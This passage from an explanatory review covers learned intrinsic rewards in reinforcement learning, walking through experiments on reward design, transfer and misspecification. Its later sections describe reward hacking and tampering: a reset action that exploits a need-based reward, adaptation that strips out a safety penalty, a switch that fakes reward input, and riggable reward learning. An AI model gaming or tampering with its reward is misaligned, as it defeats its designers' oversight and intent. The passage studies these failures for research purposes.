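A table of rewards could correct for the walls missing from the bird's model by penalising attempts to move through them. Suppose again that the bird is at the right-hand end of one corridor and the worm is at the end of the one above. If no moves go astray, going up through the wall scores 0.95, while the real route takes five moves and scores 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. To make the bird turn left, the table could penalise going up by at least 0.18. It would need a second penalty, of at least 0.09, on the middle square to stop the bird trying the wall there.

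The two numbers are the amounts by which the model overrates two impossible moves, and do not describe anything the designer wants or dislikes. They would change with the discount factor or the length of the corridor. The table could produce the same behaviour by rewarding the moves to the left instead. Sorg and colleagues did not publish the table their birds learned, so the corrections PGRD made are unknown.

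These corrections also differ from the Dark Room penalty in that they would remain after the fault disappeared, until PGRD changed them. If the sensor in the dark room started working and the model became accurate, the prediction errors would fade, and so would the penalty. If someone removed the real walls in the corridors, the model would become accurate, but the bird would still take the long way round until PGRD had changed the entries in the table.

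### Dividing the work

Liu and colleagues provide the most direct look at the weights PGRD learned. They placed two agents in a grid with a shelter at the bottom and five dead-end corridors at the top. Food appears at the end of one corridor, and once an agent gathers it, more appears in another. The shelter breaks down with probability 0.3 at each step and stays broken until an agent repairs it. The team earns a reward of 1 for gathering food and loses reward while the shelter is broken. The agents cannot communicate, so each plans with UCT and predicts the other's next action from the frequencies of its past actions.

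Each agent's internal reward was the team's objective reward plus a recency feature, whose weight PGRD learned. Both agents started at the shelter with a weight of 0, so nothing in the set-up assigned them different roles. Liu and colleagues used the same PGRD settings throughout, without tuning them.

In most of the 100 runs, one agent ended with a slightly positive weight and the other with a slightly negative one. The agent with the positive weight sought out places it had not visited recently and gathered more of the food, while the other preferred to stay where it was and looked after the shelter. Teams that learned separate rewards did a little better than teams whose members shared one learned reward, and far better than teams that used the objective reward.

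Liu and colleagues ran the same comparison on a task without natural roles, in which two agents have to trap a fleeing prey in a corner. The two weights came out about equal in most runs, and sharing one learned reward worked better than learning two. This second task is a useful check because some of their plots sort the agents by weight before averaging, which would produce a gap even if the weights differed only by chance. Their plot of individual runs avoids this problem and shows opposite weights in the first task and similar weights in the second.

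When the agents could plan far enough ahead, teams with the objective reward specialised just as much as those with learned rewards, or more, so the two roles do not come from the learned rewards alone. The learned weights gave short-sighted planners a division of labour they had trouble finding themselves. They also helped when Liu and colleagues added an action for staying put, which is useful at the shelter but not for gathering food. With the objective reward, the food gatherer wasted 1,113 of its 5,000 steps on that action at one planner setting and 683 at another. With learned rewards, it wasted 185 and 140.

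The weights also depended on how the agents modelled each other. The two agents' weights had opposite signs when each agent predicted its partner's actions from the partner's location alone. When each used the positions of both agents and the food, the average weights were negative for both agents, and the team did worse. The task, objective and feature were the same in both cases, so a negative weight does not simply mean "shelter keeper".

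### Rewards learned over many lives

A reward can encode much more when it is learned over many lives, rather than within a single life as in PGRD. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) trained rewards on families of tasks. Each life began with a new task from the family and an agent with a random policy, and only the reward carried over from earlier lives. They ran 64 lives in parallel and updated the reward 200,000 times. For a task with lives of at most 500 steps, their settings imply roughly 250 million steps, or at least half a million lives.

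Zheng and colleagues extend LIRPG by following the gradient through five policy updates instead of one and adding a learned estimate of the objective return for the rest of the agent's life. The agent trains only on the internal reward. A recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from step to step, computes this reward from everything that has happened in the agent's life so far, including the objective rewards. As a result, a square that gives an internal reward early in the agent's life can give none later.

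A task called Random ABC shows the value of this memory most clearly. A small room contains three objects, and an episode ends when the agent touches one or after ten steps. In each life, A is worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. A is worth 0 on average and C 0.25, so an agent that cared only about the next episode would always choose C. If it instead tries A once, then C, and then keeps to the better of the two, it averages about 0.385 per episode over a life of 50 episodes. This strategy relies on the reward network to remember what A was worth, because the policy cannot remember it from an earlier episode.

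Zheng and colleagues used four tasks, each with something that stays the same from life to life:

| Task | What stays the same | What the reward does | Evidence about the reward itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty Rooms | One hidden goal lies somewhere in four rooms | Pays for new places until the agent finds the goal, then for going back to it | Maps of the reward |
| Random ABC | The range of values for each object | Pays for trying A and C, then for the better one, and penalises B | Totals along paths to each object |
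| Key-Box | The agent needs a key to open any box | Leads the agent to fetch the key and open boxes | None, only returns |
| Non-stationary ABC | A and C swap values every 250 episodes | Turns negative shortly before the swap | A trace of the reward over time |

In Empty Rooms, agents learned faster with the learned reward than with the objective reward or a standard bonus for rarely visited states. The maps suggest this is because the standard bonus kept rewarding exploration after the agent had found the goal, while the learned reward stopped doing so.

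In Key-Box, agents trained on the objective reward never learned to open a box, while agents with the learned reward came close to the best possible results. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the learned reward captures the need for the key. That is plausible, since the key earns no objective reward, but here they infer it from the agents' success instead of inspecting the learned reward. The maps and paths for the other tasks are direct evidence, though they show only selected lives.

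In one further experiment, a reward network that saw only the current step did much worse than one that saw the agent's history. In another, training the reward to raise the return of single episodes, rather than of whole lives, hurt performance in every task except Empty Rooms. This is consistent with Random ABC, where trying A looks like a mistake if only the return of the current episode counts.

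### Transfer to new environments and agents

Sorg argues that rewards should carry over well to new environments because they affect behaviour through the agent's model. If a path is blocked in the new environment and the model reflects this, the planner finds another way to the same reward, whereas a policy copied from the old environment would keep running into the obstacle. However, a reward has no effect on behaviour until the agent plans or learns with it.

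The argument for transferring learned rewards is strongest when the reward specifies goals. A reward that specifies actions encodes the old route to the goal, so it should transfer no better than a policy. If shallow planning does push θ towards specifying actions, the agents that gain most from a learned reward may also learn the rewards that transfer worst.

The swap between Dark Room and Windy World supports Sorg's claim, though he calls it a small and preliminary illustration. The agent was the same in both worlds, and in each its model was wrong near one spot that it could walk around. The penalty transferred because it depends on the agent's prediction errors rather than on any particular square.

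Zheng and colleagues found that the reward trained on Random ABC was also useful to three new kinds of agents in the same environment. Some had reversed controls, so that left meant right and up meant down. Others could move diagonally, and others learned by Q-learning instead of the policy gradient method used in training.

The test with reversed controls is the most informative of these. A reward for pressing "left" would have sent the new agents the wrong way. They still learned well, so the reward must have depended on where the agent went rather than which action it took.

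Zheng and colleagues compared the learned reward with two methods that carry over a policy instead. RL² trains a policy with a memory that lasts the agent's whole lifetime, and MAML trains a starting policy that can adapt in a few updates. With the original controls, RL² did better than the learned reward because its agent could already move around at the first step, while MAML did worse. With reversed controls, both did poorly. But neither policy was trained with reversed controls, and the agents with the learned reward always start from a random policy, so they had no earlier behavior to unlearn. Training RL² on a mixture of controls might have closed the gap.

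In each successful test, what the reward had captured still held in the new setting, where either the model still had one bad spot or the objects still had the same ranges of value. An old reward can do harm when this changes. Guo and colleagues found that keeping the weight from a previous task hurt performance in longer tasks. Similarly, the reward that kept a short-lived agent away from fish would hurt an agent with time to learn fishing.

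### Whether θ can be read as a goal

What the agent tries to do depends on its planner as well as on θ, which specifies the goal in the sense that the agent plans or learns to maximise the internal reward. Suppose PGRD adds 0.3 to the reward for every action on one square. At planning depth 0 this changes nothing, because the scores of all actions on that square rise equally and the bird ignores the square's rewards when it is elsewhere. If the bird looks one step ahead, the same 0.3 gives it a reason to go there. A reader therefore needs to know the planner to tell whether the 0.3 marks a subgoal or has no effect.

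Recovering the designer's goals is harder still. A few episodes before the values swap in Non-stationary ABC, the learned reward begins to punish the agent for going to the best object, even though the designer still wants it to go there. The punishment makes the agent's policy more random, so the agent adapts faster after the swap. Someone who saw only those few episodes would conclude that the designer disliked the object. In the food and shelter task, the designer had one objective for the whole team, and PGRD turned it into two weights with opposite signs.

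Zheng and colleagues describe a reward as knowledge of what to do and a policy as knowledge of how to do it. This description fits the results with reversed controls, but it is not true of rewards in general. Sorg's dictating reward, for example, consists entirely of instructions about how to act. Even a reward that passes the reversed-controls test might prescribe a particular path of squares, which would be revealed by moving the objects or blocking the path, but not by changing the buttons.

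Another way to separate goals from corrections would be to give a learned reward to an agent that lacks the fault the reward was learned to correct. A correction should then become useless or harmful, while a goal should still be worth pursuing. Sorg doesn't report this test in his experiment on planning depth. He searched for a separate reward at each depth, but gives each reward's return only at the depth it was tuned for.

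## Whether adaptation corrects a badly specified reward

A designer can misspecify either the internal reward or the objective reward. PGRD adjusts the internal reward's parameters, θ, to raise the measured objective return. If a bad internal reward lowers that return, the gradient indicates how to change θ to improve it. But following the gradient makes the agent better at maximizing the objective reward even when that reward is wrong.

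Sorg sets the second problem aside by assuming that designers understand their own preferences, though he acknowledges that they often don't. His example is a self-driving car whose designer rewards it for reaching its destination and punishes it for crashing. The car may then drive on the shoulder, because the designer included no penalty for doing so.

Adaptation could also remove a safeguard. Suppose the designer includes a penalty for driving on the shoulder in the internal reward but leaves it out of the objective. If the shoulder is quicker, the car earns more objective reward when the penalty is smaller, so PGRD will tend to shrink the penalty. Holding the penalty constant might not help, since PGRD could raise other rewards until they outweigh it.

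### Learning how much of an added reward to use

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, studied the first kind of mistake. A designer supplies an extra reward f, which may be good or bad, and the algorithm learns how much weight z to give it in each situation:

$$R(s,a;\theta)=R_O(s,a)+z(s,a;\theta)\,f(s,a)$$

A weight of 1 keeps the extra reward as given, 0 removes it, and a negative weight reverses its sign. The agent learns its policy with PPO. Hu and colleagues tried three ways to estimate how θ affects that policy. The first makes the weight an input to the policy, so the policy can be differentiated directly with respect to the weight. The second differentiates through one policy update, as LIRPG does, and the third also includes the effects of earlier updates.

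The main test was cartpole, in which the agent pushes a cart to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps. The objective reward is −1 when the pole falls and 0 otherwise. All the weights started at 1, so the agent initially used the extra reward unchanged.

When the extra reward penalised the agent by 0.1 for bringing the pole closer to upright, adding it to the objective kept performance low throughout training. With continuous actions, the policy-input method reached about 130 steps, and the two methods that differentiate through updates reached about 180, close to PPO trained without the extra reward. The learned weights were negative, which turned the penalty into a bonus. With discrete actions, the same two methods did better than PPO trained without the extra reward.

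That last result is not very surprising, because a reward that is wrong in every state is as informative as one that is right in every state once the algorithm has learned to reverse its sign. Hu and colleagues also tried random extra rewards between −1 and 1, which have no consistent sign to reverse. With these rewards and discrete actions, all three methods reached about 150 steps, compared with 170 for PPO alone. The methods did better than simply adding the random reward, but they did not remove all the harm.

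A single weight for all states learned faster than any of the three methods when the extra reward was uniformly good or uniformly bad. It did worse than all three when the reward was helpful with the pole leaning one way and harmful with it leaning the other. A designer who doesn't know where an extra reward goes wrong needs weights that can vary by state, even though they slow learning.

Hu and colleagues also trained five simulated robots with an extra reward that favours an average joint torque below 0.25. They took this reward from research on safety constraints, but treated it as something that might hinder the objective. For the one-legged Hopper, the two update-based methods first reduced the torque, then raised it again, and earned far more objective reward than the methods that used the extra reward in full.

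This change corrects the internal reward if the objective reward includes everything the designer wants. But if the designer meant the torque limit to protect the motors, the algorithm has removed that protection. The algorithm cannot distinguish the two cases because it uses only the objective reward as evidence.

### Good advice that failed and bad advice that worked

Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, gave the algorithm more freedom. Their method, BARFI, learns

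$$R(s,a;\theta)=\theta_1(s,a)+\theta_2(s)\,R_O(s,a)+\theta_3(s)\,f(s,a)$$

BARFI can reweight the objective and the extra reward in each state, and add a new reward. It uses the implicit gradient and approximates the inverse matrix this requires with a series of matrix-vector products, so time and memory grow linearly with the number of parameters.

BARFI also learns the agent's discount factor γ and maximises the objective return minus a penalty proportional to γ. The penalty favours rewards that work even for a short-sighted agent. For example, rewarding each step towards a goal can guide such an agent when a reward at the goal alone would be too distant to affect its choices.

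Gupta and colleagues compared BARFI with two other ways of using the extra reward, adding it directly and using it as the potential in potential-based shaping. The comparison used two tasks, cartpole and MountainCar. A perfect score in their version of cartpole is 500. In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and scores run from 0 to 1.

| Task and extra reward | BARFI | Added directly | Used as a potential |
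|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, bonus for copying a good policy | 487.2 | 498.9 | 8.98 |
| Cartpole, bonus for copying a bad policy | 475.5 | 9.04 | 500 |
| MountainCar, bonus for copying a good policy | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| MountainCar, bonus for speed | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.00 |

BARFI was the only method that did well in every row. The odd results are in the last column, where good advice for cartpole led to failure and bad advice led to a perfect score.

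This happens because the bonus depends on the action. Potential-based shaping in effect subtracts the current potential from the return. If the potential depends only on the state, the subtraction doesn't affect the choice of action. Gupta and colleagues prove that shaping then leaves the average policy gradient unchanged, though it can make the estimates noisier. But if the potential is a bonus of 1 for a recommended action, shaping subtracts 1 from the return for that action. It therefore discouraged the good policy in the first row and the bad policy in the second. The column's results provide little evidence about potentials that depend only on the state, which the original guarantee covers.

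In a grid world, the objective reward was 100 for reaching a corner, and the extra reward was 50 for entering the centre square. An agent that kept leaving and re-entering the centre could collect 50 every two steps. With a discount of 0.95, that would be worth 50/(1 − 0.95²), or about 513, far more than the reward for reaching the corner. BARFI learned a negative weight for the extra reward at the centre, and the agent went to the corner.

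BARFI also coped with a larger problem, in which the simulated robot HalfCheetah earned objective reward for moving forward and the extra reward penalised the effort it used. All the methods learned with the original penalty. With a penalty four times as large, only BARFI and a variant that stores and differentiates every policy update made progress on average over 15 runs.

These results show that the complete method can recover from a bad extra reward. They don't show how much of the recovery comes from giving that reward less weight, because BARFI can also use θ₁ to learn an entirely new reward. The map of weights in the grid world is more direct evidence, since it shows the weight on the extra reward.

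All of these repairs also require objective reward that varies with behaviour. In Hu and colleagues' cartpole task, each fall provides that variation. In the grid world, an agent that circled the centre and never reached the corner would receive no objective reward, and PGRD with λ = 0 would then leave θ unchanged, however bad the internal reward was. A bad enough internal reward can therefore prevent the agent from collecting the evidence needed to correct it.

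### An exploit that was absent from the search

In the tests by Hu and Gupta and their colleagues, the reward was faulty from the start. The newer *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) added a fault after the search for a reward had finished. The search was evolutionary rather than gradient-based, so the results are only indirect evidence about PGRD.

The tasks are small grid worlds with keys, doors and boxes. The internal reward adds to the task reward a payment for satisfying four needs: to see something new, to pick an object up, to drop one, and to toggle a door or box. Each need h_k starts at 0.5 in every episode. An event lowers the matching need, and some needs grow back over time. The payment is the fall in the total drive D:

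$$D(h)=\sum_k v_k h_k^2,\qquad \text{payment}_t=D(h_t)-D(h_{t+1})$$

The search chose twelve numbers in total: the weights v_k, how far each event lowers its need, and how fast each need grows back. CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that moves its sampling towards candidates that did well, tried 120 rewards on two training tasks. A random search tried another 120.

The best reward function CMA-ES found put a weight of 0.632 on the need to pick things up, and one pickup reduced that need to zero. The first pickup in an episode therefore gave a reward of 0.632 × 0.5², or about 0.16. The need never grew back, so later pickups gave no reward. The same was true of dropping and toggling.

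Metoyer then froze the selected rewards and trained new agents with PPO, including on KeyCorridor, a task that the search had not used. The score is the average success rate over the whole of training, or the area under the learning curve, and each figure averages 20 runs:

| Reward | DoorKey (training) | UnlockPickup (training) | KeyCorridor (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.286 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
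| Bonus for novelty | 0.603 | 0.006 | 0.064 |
| Best from random search | 0.867 | 0.294 | 0.298 |
| Best from CMA-ES | 0.837 | 0.349 | 0.457 |
| Hand-designed | 0.903 | 0.073 | 0.768 |

The CMA-ES reward helped a good deal on the held-out task, but only 4 of its 20 agents reached a 90% success rate by the end. All 20 agents with the hand-designed reward did. On this task, that reward was given only for exploring, picking up keys and opening the locked door. Its designers had specified which events matter, while the searched rewards were limited to generic events. Because there was only one held-out task, the evidence for transfer is encouraging but limited.

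Metoyer next retrained agents on DoorKey with the CMA-ES reward and a new action that set every need to zero. An agent that takes this action at the first step receives the whole drive as reward, about 0.64. The average score fell from 0.829 to 0.136, and the number of agents that solved the task fell from 20 to 4. Before running the test, Metoyer had publicly registered a prediction of a collapse.

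The reset raised the agents' average reward from the needs only from 0.592 to 0.637 per episode, because the reward's form caps the total at about 0.64. An agent could also press once and then solve the task, collecting almost all of both rewards. The combined reward therefore still favoured solving the task, and the failure was in the agents' learning.

A likely reason is that, after the reset, the first pickup, drop and toggle no longer earn a reward, so the agent has to discover the solution from the task reward alone. That would explain a fall to the level of agents with only the task reward, but the score was even lower, at 0.136 compared with their 0.286. Metoyer did not formally test the difference between these two scores, and the two groups used different random seeds.

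### Whether continued adaptation would recover

Metoyer's experiment did not test whether adaptation corrects a badly specified reward, because the reward stayed fixed after the reset became available. The agents still solved the task in some episodes, so an online gradient method would have had some successes to learn from. If pressing the reset made success less likely, the method could learn to lower the reward for pressing it.

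The simplest repair would be to shrink all the weights towards zero. This would remove the internal reward for the reset, but also for the helpful events, leaving the agent with only the task reward. To recover fully, the agent would need to remove the reward for the reset while keeping the reward for helpful events.

Metoyer's formula can represent a reward that removes the incentive to press reset. Suppose the needs to pick up and to toggle each have a weight of 0.4, and one event is enough to satisfy each need. Satisfying each then gives a reward of 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1. Suppose also that the need to drop things has a weight of −1, that dropping has no effect on it, and that new views have a weight of zero. Only the reset can change the need to drop things, and doing so lowers the reward by 0.25. A reset at the start therefore gives 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.25 = −0.05, so the agent no longer gains by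 pressing it. This reward might not teach the task as well as the original, because it gives nothing for dropping objects or seeing new views.

To get there, an online method would have to move the weight on dropping from 0.966 to −1, and the rewards in between might be worse than the reward at either end. The correction is easier for LIRPG and BARFI, since each can learn a separate reward for each action and could penalise the reset directly.

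The speed at which θ adapts may matter as much as the form of the reward. If θ adapts slowly, the agent may already have learned to rely on the reset, but if it adapts quickly, the agent has to learn from a reward that keeps changing. Bahrpeyma notes that the relationship between the rate of adaptation and the learner's stability is unresolved, and that the established guarantees for shaping cover fixed signals. A direct test would make the reset available partway through training and compare agents whose reward keeps adapting with agents whose reward is frozen.

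### Whether an agent can influence its own reward

An agent whose actions affect its reward function might have a reason to influence how that function is learned. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses agents that try to maximise a reward function while learning which one is correct. In its example, a child will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. A child who adopts banking as a goal gets a reward of 10 for becoming a banker, while one who adopts medicine gets 1 for becoming a doctor.

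They define a learning process as uninfluenceable if it only discovers facts about the environment. Let h be everything the agent has done and observed, μ a possible environment and ξ the agent's initial beliefs about which environment it is in. The process ρ is uninfluenceable if there is a rule η, linking environments to reward functions, such that

$$P(R\mid h,\rho)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h,\xi)$$

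The agent's actions can then change what it knows about μ, but not which reward function is correct in μ. If the child is sure that the parents agree, asking either one reveals the answer without changing it.

A weaker condition, unriggability, requires only that the expected reward function be the same whatever policy the agent follows. The process is unriggable if each parent is equally likely to say either career, independently of the other, because the child then expects an even mixture of the two rewards whichever parent it asks. But when the parents disagree, the choice of parent still determines which reward the child learns. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose its own reward by choosing whom to ask.

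Riggable processes can lead to wasteful behaviour. Suppose asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 whichever career is correct. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get after asking the father. Asking the father would have been better under either reward function alone. In a grid-world version, both parents would say "doctor". An agent that knew this avoided them and collected the banker's money. This was worth 4.9 under its own uncertain reward but −0.1 under the doctor's reward.

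If we treat the final θ as the reward function PGRD has learned, PGRD is generally riggable by this definition, because θ depends on what the agent does. But the agents that Armstrong and colleagues describe choose actions according to the reward function they expect to end up with, whereas PGRD's planner holds θ fixed and scores every imagined future with the current internal reward. It therefore assigns no value to changing θ to make later rewards easier to obtain.

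The outer update has no such protection, because it reinforces whatever choices come before a high measured objective reward. Suppose the bird's grid contained a switch that made the worm counter register a worm. The bird could press it at every step, far more often than it could eat a worm. After a few accidental presses, PGRD would raise the internal reward for the switch and the squares leading to it. The trace could also credit an action that raised the objective reward by changing θ, if the benefit came soon enough. Small step sizes would keep this effect weak.

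Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), ask when an agent has an incentive to interfere with its reward process. As Metoyer summarises their work, they distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with its input. Metoyer's reset is input tampering because it changes the needs that the reward depends on, not the formula. The bird's switch is also input tampering. Planning with a fixed θ removes an incentive to change the reward function, but if the internal reward includes registered worms, a planner whose model predicts the switch's effect could still plan to press it.

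Armstrong and colleagues propose using a counterfactual to remove an agent's incentive to influence its reward function. If an agent is told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now, it can write the reward itself. If it is told instead to maximise what the person would have written had the agent never been switched on, it gains nothing by writing in the envelope. The designer has to define such a process rigorously in advance, and they expect that any process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

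This remedy would matter most for PGRD if the objective reward were itself learned from people during the run. It would not protect the worm counter, because the bird could still press the switch even if the designer were certain that a worm is worth 1.
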